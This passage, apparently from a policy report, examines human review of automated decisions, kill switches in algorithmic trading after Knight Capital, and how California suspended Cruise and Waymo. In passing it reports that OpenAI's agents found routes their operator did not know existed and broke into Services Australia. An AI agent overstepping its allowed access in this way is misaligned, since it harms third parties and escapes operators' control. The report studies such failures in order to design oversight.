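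Under Article 11, a platform must give a worker written reasons for a suspension or closure by the day it takes effect, and the worker can discuss the decision with a contact person at the platform. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the platform replies to a request for review. A courier who asks for a review 10 days after the decision might not get an answer until day 24, which is 10 days after that deadline.

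When one person's complaint reveals an infringement, the directive also requires the platform to take steps to prevent more of them, which can include modifying the software or no longer using it. Most rights to review don't require this, so a company can reinstate one driver and keep applying the faulty rule to everyone else.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It isn't yet clear how many did, but Germany almost certainly missed the deadline. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that no draft had appeared by 28 September, three days after the upper house of parliament asked the government for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* lists Hungary as having taken no steps. O'Byrne's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports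 that Ireland had begun work on legislation by March. An EU directive does not normally bind a private company until national law gives effect to it, so a courier in Berlin still has to rely mainly on Article 22.

### Looser rights in Britain and Colorado

Britain has relaxed its prohibition on significant automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Companies can now make most of these decisions as long as they tell the person and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

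Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is close to the Amsterdam court's test. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. But a British driver now gains less by proving that the reviewers did nothing, because a fully automated closure can be lawful if the safeguards are in place. Drivers' protection therefore depends almost entirely on those safeguards.

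Colorado takes a similar approach in a law that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's broader AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer. This is wider than the EU rule, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can't avoid the Colorado law by having an employee click on the final answer.

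When such a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary explains. The person can then request correction of wrong personal data, and "meaningful human review" of the decision. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists what the statute requires of the reviewer, who must be trained and must:

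- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it

This definition is more useful than "human intervention", and Uber's account of its two employees would not have met it without evidence of what they looked at. The right to correct data is narrower. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) notes that this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A person can correct a wrong income figure but has to use the review to challenge what the system inferred from an accurate one.

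The main weakness is that companies owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank might argue that reviewing a refused mortgage is reasonable but reviewing a refused $300 credit line is not, even though the smaller sum may matter more to the applicant. The applicant cannot challenge that argument in court. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation first. An attorney general with limited staff will tend to pursue repeated violations, which leaves the company to decide whether reviewing an individual refusal is reasonable.

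### A pause that nobody has to request

A right to human review on request helps people who know that a system decided against them, understand that they can object, and are well enough to do so. California's bill AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, would instead have relied on a trigger for companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with users. Once triggered, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a person had reviewed the exchange.

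The bill's author, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, first proposed a 20-minute pause with no human review, as BillTrack50 summarises it. The April version added the reviewer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analysis sets out the sequence:

1. The operator monitors conversations for a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The system must judge it in context and may not rely on keywords alone.
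2. After the first such statement, the chatbot warns the user that another will cause a pause, and gives contact details for the 988 crisis line.
3. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot stops conversing at once and shows the crisis line again.
4. A human moderator, employed or engaged by the operator, reviews the statement in context, chooses a response under the operator's published policy, and records the reasons. Only then can the pause end.

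The moderator could resume the conversation, suspend the account or notify the authorities. The bill did not require any particular one of these actions. It also set no deadline for the review, so a user who triggered the pause at three in the morning might have had to wait until the office opened.

Perez observes that US state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. The PAUSE bill would have been a partial exception, because it required the operator to interrupt its own chatbot.

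A case in the committee's analysis shows why what the moderator does after the pause matters as much as the pause itself. OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then found she had opened another account. The bill would have required a moderator to record the reasons for the response, but the operator would still have written the policy on when to call the police.

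Two Assembly committees approved the bill with no votes against it, and the full Assembly passed it. It then stalled in the Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) record shows that three hearings were cancelled in June at the author's request. The Senate's privacy committee held its final hearing of the cycle on 29 June, and the bill lapsed with the two-year session.

Pellerin gave no reason in the legislative record. Industry opposition probably contributed. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, announced on 22 June, the day of the second cancellation, that it opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. CCIA argued that the definition could cover speech that was not a crisis, that the fixed wording would stop companies from following better clinical advice, and that human review could expose people's most sensitive conversations.

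The privacy objection is serious, because a user who fears that a stranger will read the chat may say less, or move to a service that offers no help. But that exposure already exists to some extent, since OpenAI's published policy, which the committee quotes, allows staff to review flagged content. Limits on who may read a flagged chat and how long the operator keeps it would meet much of the objection. The missing deadline was a bigger flaw, because the bill's supporters were relying on a human to respond when, in Pellerin's words, "every minute matters".

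### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs the record behind the decision. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score of 92 out of 100 can do little except agree with it. For an agent, the record includes its instructions, the sources it read and the steps it took, preferably from logs the agent cannot alter. The affected person needs enough of the same material to point out what is wrong. For example, a driver accused of fraud without any details wouldn't know to explain that two accounts use the same phone because two brothers share it.

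Reviewing also takes time, which these laws mostly leave to the company. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to addressing this by requiring sufficient staff. An employee who has to confirm 300 account closures in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. Even a trained and authorised employee may then have no time to read the file or telephone anyone.

Reviewers must be able to reverse decisions in practice, not just on paper. A company can check this by counting reversals. If reviewers have upheld all of the last 5,000 decisions, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving decisions without examining them. Giving them a few cases with known errors would help show which.

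All of these laws are weakest on the reviewer's independence. Uber required two employees to agree, but both belonged to the same team and followed the same protocols, so the second employee's agreement may have added little. The PAUSE bill's moderator would have worked for the operator and applied the operator's policy. The directive's protection against reprisals helps, but the reviewer still works for the company. At a minimum, the reviewer should have played no part in the original decision and should not report to a manager whose targets depend on it. The reviewer should also form a view before seeing the system's answer, to guard against automation bias.

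### Cost and volume

Companies' most common objection, that they make too many decisions for people to review, is a good argument against human approval of every decision but a much weaker one against review on request. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications a day and 5 per cent of those applicants ask for a review. At twenty minutes each, the 50 reviews take just under 17 hours, or a little more than two full-time employees. If the lender's rules are so poor that half the applicants object, the reviews take ten times as much staff time, which gives the lender a reason to improve the rules.

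The cost of monitoring chatbots is harder to estimate because reviews can start without a request. The Assembly committee cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. If a tenth of them triggered a pause and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 233 moderators working 40 hours a week. That figure is worldwide, and California's share would be far smaller. A large developer could afford this, but the developer of a small companion app might not be able to, and would have a strong incentive to make its detector less sensitive.

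Some decisions are too frequent and too small for anyone to review individually. In a 2026 collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants argue that Uber breaches Article 22 each time its software allocates a ride or sets the driver's pay for it. No company could have an employee set every fare, but even if the claim succeeds, Uber could try to show that automation is necessary for its contract with drivers and offer review on request. Reviewing three months of fares would help a driver more than disputing one trip, because underpayment of a few cents a ride is noticeable only in the total.

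A better objection is that human review can be too slow. A platform that suspects a stolen account at midnight has good reason to block it before a reviewer is available, since every minute of delay could cost passengers or drivers money. The directive appears to prohibit automatic suspensions, even overnight, so platforms will need reviewers on call. They could also hold a single suspicious payout while the driver keeps working, which may do too little harm to count as a suspension. Outside platform work, an automatic block followed by human review within hours would be a reasonable compromise, provided the block expires if nobody reviews it.

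## Kill switches and named managers in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators already require automatic blocks on software that trades shares. In the EU, firms must also decide in advance who can lift some of those blocks. Britain makes named senior managers answer to regulators for their part of the business. The case for such rules rests partly on the example of Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $460 million one morning in August 2012 because nobody stopped a faulty program in time.

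### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

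In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Any order with that setting would therefore activate Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop.

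The first sign of trouble came at 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, the server kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' requests. The 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

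Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where these came from.

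Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. When Knight finally stopped sending orders, after about 45 minutes, it held unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of trading.

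Knight's broken router also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some got a worse price than they otherwise would have and others a better one, and they had no way of knowing why.

### A trigger, a person and a rehearsal

Knight had plenty of information that morning, but no rule that required staff to stop trading in response. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In the SEC's account, nobody had the specific job of ordering a disconnection.

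A rehearsed team would probably have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the fault afterwards. It would not have needed to understand Power Peg to see that the router was buying billions of dollars of shares nobody had ordered. A repair to a live system can also be wrong, as it was here.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices to the market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 after closing only the holes it had found.

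The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6 per cent of what the failure had cost the firm. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls, and could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval. The consultant had to certify that the controls were adequate, return within 180 days to check how they worked in practice, and take no other work from Knight for two years afterwards. METR and Redwood had much less independence when they investigated OpenAI's agents. The SEC imposed its terms on Knight more than fourteen months after the failure, too late to affect the firm's first decision to resume trading.

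### The American market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. The case against Knight was the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). About 500 brokers now have to comply with it, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*.

The rule requires limits that apply before a trade takes place. A broker's systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a set credit or capital limit. They must also catch orders that look like duplicates, and orders whose price or size suggests an error, whether singly or over a short period. The catering wholesaler's £2,500 cap on its purchasing agent would fall short of this standard, because it was applied to each of the thirty glove orders separately, without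 regard to the others.

A broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. DFIN (2026), a compliance software company, explains that some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's own identity without adequate controls. The same principle would suit AI agents. The operator whose account pays for the orders should set the spending limit, and the agent should be unable to change it.

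According to the SEC, each year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC treated as a violation even though the wording was a drafting error. The review behind the certificate was the more serious weakness. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, all believing that Knight complied, but the firm's original assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

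Personal certification gives an executive a reason to ask hard questions, but Knight's experience shows that nine people can sign in good faith without any of them asking the most important one. The SEC's order penalised the company but did not charge the chief executive. A better certificate for an AI agent would record when the last practice stop took place, how long it took and who carried it out.

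### Stopping and restarting under the EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is much more specific about how a firm should stop its trading software. It requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every market the firm uses. Several of its other requirements relate closely to what went wrong at Knight.

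| Failure at Knight | Requirement in the EU regulation |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the technician's work | A person designated by senior management reviews every material change beforehand |
| The router kept repeating orders | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated staff member re-enables it |
| The monitoring screen raised no alerts | Alerts reach staff within five seconds of the event |
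| Staff could not trace the positions | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order |
| Staff had no procedure for disconnecting | The firm has a policy on using the kill function and a shutdown plan, which it tests every year |

The automatic switch-off would probably have helped Knight most. At Knight's average rate, a five-second alert would have arrived after about 7,400 trades, and someone would still have had to read it and act. An automatic limit stops the system without waiting for anyone, and a person can then take longer to decide whether to restart it. For AI agents that act faster than people can follow, this division of work is more realistic than asking someone to approve each step.

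The regulation sets weaker requirements for restarting a trading system than for submitting a single blocked order. If a firm wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked, risk management staff must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it. The designated staff member alone can re-enable an entire system after it has switched itself off, and the regulation states no standard of evidence for doing so. It would make more sense to require verification by risk management staff in both cases.

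The trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must both monitor trading in real time. The risk control function does not report to the trader and can challenge them. Uber's two fraud reviewers did not have comparable independence.

Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must test its contact procedures, including its out-of-hours procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Compliance staff must also be in constant contact with whoever can use the kill function, or be able to use it themselves. If OpenAI and Services Australia had been under a similar duty, the right people might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner.

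A firm that buys its trading software from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting the rules and must know enough about the product to do so. An operator that rents an AI agent may find that knowledge hard to get, since even the provider cannot always explain why a language model chose a particular action. The operator can still know what the agent has permission to do, which limits apply and how to cut it off.

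### Britain's named senior managers

The rules described so far mostly bind firms. Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis, to hold individuals accountable as well. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run it together. The FCA oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

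A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before someone takes up a senior management role. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. If an algorithm runs out of control, the regulator can look up who was responsible for it without waiting for the firm to decide whom to blame. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. To hold a manager liable for a breach, the regulator has to show that the manager failed to do what someone in that position could reasonably have done.

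It is hard to establish how often regulators have sanctioned individuals under the regime, but one case shows how the duty applies to technology. In 2018, many customers of the bank TSB lost access to their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system. In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who deploys an AI agent because its provider promised it was safe should expect the same criticism. However, the fine came five years after the failure, and a single case is weak evidence that the threat of punishment changes what managers do.

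The government now wants to halve the burden the regime places on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation and let regulators set their own. It would do the same with the Certification Regime, under which firms vouch each year for less senior staff whose work could do significant harm. Several respondents to the consultation considered the yearly certificate a formality. Many respondents were firms that bear the regime's costs, but their complaint fits what happened with Knight's certificates.

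A bill to make these changes had appeared by July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter, *SMCR+ View* (2026). Much will depend on the rules that regulators write afterwards. Regulators could cut much of the paperwork and still keep the most useful part of the regime, a record of who is responsible for what, made before anything goes wrong.

The FCA (2026) has relaxed its rule on filling a senior post at short notice. Since 24 April, a firm has had twelve weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. The replacement can do the job until the regulator decides, and must follow the conduct rules for senior managers during that time. This matters because a vacancy would otherwise leave nobody answerable for an agent that runs every night.

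### What British regulators expect of firms that use agents

In December 2025, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The FCA confirmed this position on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress.

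It is harder to define a reasonable step when the agent does most of the work. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, examined how well the rules would work as people hand over more decisions. It found that the regime works well while people operate the AI, collaborate with it or act as its consultants. It works less well once they only approve or observe what the system does, because real human control is then difficult to prove, according to a summary by the software company Aveni. No respondent wanted to change the accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), but the review asked the FCA to clarify how the model applies.

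Parliament's Treasury Committee had similarly asked for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected that the examples showed little of what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

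Rundle's objection still applies after the November statement. A senior manager now knows that controls must work in real time, but has to guess how much monitoring the FCA would consider enough. Regulators can be more precise, as the EU was when it specified the five-second alert and the yearly test in its trading rules. Such figures would need to vary with the agent's task, but a requirement to rehearse a stop could apply to every agent.

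The Bank of England is more concerned with the effects of many agents acting at once. In her speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents which respond alike to the same events could make a market panic worse (Breeden, 2026). She raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. She also called it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes, and said the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

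Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, as Breeden acknowledged, so this danger still mostly lies in the future. Rules aimed at single firms would not necessarily prevent it, because each firm's agent could stay within its own limits while hundreds of them sold the same shares. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause this kind of herding.

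### How far the trading rules fit other agents

The wholesaler could copy the EU's automatic switch-off almost unchanged. If a switch-off had stopped its purchasing agent from buying gloves after five orders until the purchasing manager made a decision, the wholesaler would have ordered £12,000 worth instead of £72,000. It could also adopt the independent monitor, the out-of-hours contact and the yearly test without waiting for a law. The requirement for a named senior manager is harder to copy because the British regime covers financial firms. Britain's driverless car law also provides for nominated individuals, but wholesalers don't have to tell a regulator who is responsible for their agents.

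A broker's orders also pass through a known connection to the market, where the broker can check them all. An agent with a browser, an email account and a company card can act through dozens of services, and OpenAI's agents found routes that their operator did not know existed. A limit on one connection does little if the agent can use another. Trading risk is also easy to measure, because a firm can add up its positions in dollars throughout the day, whereas the harm done by the supermarket's recruitment agent became visible only when an analyst compared the results for two groups of applicants.

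The biggest difference is what a stop can undo. An exchange keeps unfilled orders in a standard form and will cancel them on request, so one command can withdraw thousands. No such command exists for an email someone has read, a file an agent has copied or a job applicant it has rejected. The operator has to contact each recipient and rely on their cooperation.

A kill function can cancel only unfilled orders. It could not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades, and the firm still had to close billions of dollars of positions after the router stopped. The EU regulation therefore also requires a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. An AI agent's operator needs a similar plan for half-finished work, with a person assigned to carry it out.

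Many operators have more time to intervene than Knight did. A trading firm may lose money if it holds an order for a second, but a wholesaler can often leave its agent's orders in a queue until one of its buyers arrives in the morning. Until the wholesaler releases the queue, it can cancel every order in it with one command, much as a trading firm can cancel its unfilled orders. Urgent purchases could skip the queue, as long as they count towards a strict limit on the night's total.

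## How California suspends and readmits driverless taxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless taxis need, and it can suspend or restrict them immediately. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which General Motors controlled, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, from the state's freeways but let its taxis keep working on city streets. Both companies developed the driving system and ran the taxis, so each was both provider and operator.

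### A safety manoeuvre that made things worse

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

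The car moved a second time because Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, and the software mistook this one for a side impact. Cruise told regulators that its remote assistance centre was connected to the car at the time, but the software moved the car without human approval, and remote staff gave their first input only after its final stop. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system should halt in a safe state, but misidentifying the collision led the software to choose the wrong state.

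### What Cruise showed the regulator

Officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop and that Cruise did not mention that the car then moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the longer video on 13 October.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, they concluded that staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video, but a bad internet connection may have frozen or blanked out the part showing the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but none of them told the officials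 what they had missed. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. City officials who watched the same video that afternoon on a working connection noticed the second movement and asked about it.

The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That conclusion deserves caution because the lawyers were working for the companies, did not interview any regulators, and could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence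 A Federal Investigation*. The charge did not concern the DMV meeting, but it suggests the lawyers' finding was too lenient.

### The end of Cruise's taxi service

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, stopping its taxi service. It gave two grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second mattered because the DMV needed Cruise's own data to judge whether the cars were safe. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension and let the company continue testing with a safety driver.

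The DMV also sent Cruise eight requests that the company had to satisfy before the agency would consider reinstatement. They included an analysis of the root cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, an explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first, and everything it had given NHTSA. Anthropic had no comparable list when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026.

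Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country within days and recalled 950 of its driving systems to correct the pull-over fault. In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. A consent order also required the company to plan how to improve its reporting, as CarPro notes. The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

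These fines were small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing permission to operate almost certainly cost Cruise more. Cruise never regained its driverless permit. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and the taxi service did not return. The suspension must have made that decision easier, though it's hard to separate its effect from the expense of running the business.

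### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's cars had already entered closed construction zones in the spring of 2026. SFist (2026) quotes a Bay Area passenger whose taxi drove through cones and past construction trucks at high speed, with police behind it. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Waymo's own safety committee suspended freeway service in Phoenix, and in May the company paused freeway rides more widely.

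Waymo then issued its sixth recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's taxi permit and its driverless testing permit.

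According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV said Waymo's cars posed an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything. That is a weak defence because the fault had recurred after a recall, and road workers should not have to wait for a collision before the DMV acts. The DMV acted within six days, compared with 22 in the Cruise case, but the order did not become public until 17 November.

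Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The DMV has no power in the last three, but a fault in shared software would affect cars there too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo still offers city rides and tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable for lifting the ban.

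### The rules since April 2026

Before this year, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, let the DMV impose such limits itself. The table summarises the main provisions for driverless taxis, mostly from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

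| Subject | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | Grounds include an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information, undisclosed driving functions, and an open federal recall of the driving system (for affected cars only) |
| Suspension after 30 days' notice | Grounds include an unreasonable risk, misleading data and failure to answer the DMV's questions |
| Lesser restrictions | Fewer cars or hours, limits on area, road type or weather, or a test driver or support worker in the car |
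| Crash reports | The DMV receives the full federal crash report, on the federal deadline |
| Quarterly reports | Mileage, system failures, and cars that got stuck in traffic and needed a person to move them |
| Traffic violations | Since 1 July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance; the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |
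| Emergencies | Within two minutes of an official's message, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid an area; it must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds |
| Remote staff | They need training, a driving licence and the ability to immobilise a car |

The emergency rules address a failure that the State Assembly's paper describes. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. A taxi stopped in a traffic lane can be dangerous, so officials need someone who can move cars as well as someone who can stop them.

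A notice of noncompliance carries no set penalty, unlike a human driver's traffic ticket. The DMV says repeated or severe violations can lead to restrictions and eventually suspension, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Under the rules, no set number of notices triggers a review, so companies can't tell when to expect one and the DMV can more easily let violations accumulate.

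A company that receives an immediate suspension or restriction has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or someone the director appoints from the department, so the first review is not independent.

### The company holds the evidence

In the Cruise case, the DMV's first decision about the car's safety depended on a video call that Cruise controlled. The department can now demand footage, software versions and a list of every similar incident, and can suspend a permit if the company doesn't respond. Whoever completes a report in a permit application must sign it under penalty of perjury, but the continuing duties otherwise fall on the company.

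These powers work best when the DMV knows what to ask for. At a traffic stop, for example, an officer leaves the notice of noncompliance inside the car, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. Each car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form nobody can overwrite, and the data must be kept for three years. The rule does not expressly cover the time after a collision, when the Cruise car dragged the woman. The DMV can request that footage, but it would be safer to require the company to preserve it and send an unedited copy after every serious crash.

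The same problem arises with other AI agents. OpenAI's staff knew about their agents' break-in at Services Australia for weeks before the agency did. Penalties for misleading a regulator help, but they usually come after the regulator has made its first decision on incomplete evidence.

### What the DMV must see before a restart

To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data describing how it has fixed the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules set no deadline for that decision, require no outside test and don't specify how much data is enough. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

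Waymo's return to the freeways after the May incidents shows why "reliably" needs a number. If its supervised cars encountered 300 freeway closures and entered none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 500 closures a week would enter about five. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a failure, and a failure would have to include any case where a specialist took over to prevent an entry. Waymo could gather some of this evidence in simulation, but the DMV would then have to check that the simulated closures resemble real ones.

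The DMV could reduce the risk further by readmitting cars in stages, starting with only a few cars or certain hours. It did something similar with another company, Pony.ai. After revoking Pony.ai's permit over a 2021 crash, it reinstated the company on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

### The cost of stopping too much

Waymo says its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. If that is right, suspending the whole service and moving every passenger into a human-driven car would lead to about 100 injury crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars would have had 18.

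Waymo made this comparison itself and has an obvious interest in the result. The size of the benefit also depends on which human drivers it uses as a benchmark, and during a suspension some passengers would take a train or stay at home instead of riding with a human driver. Even so, a complete suspension would reduce safety unless the true figure were much lower.

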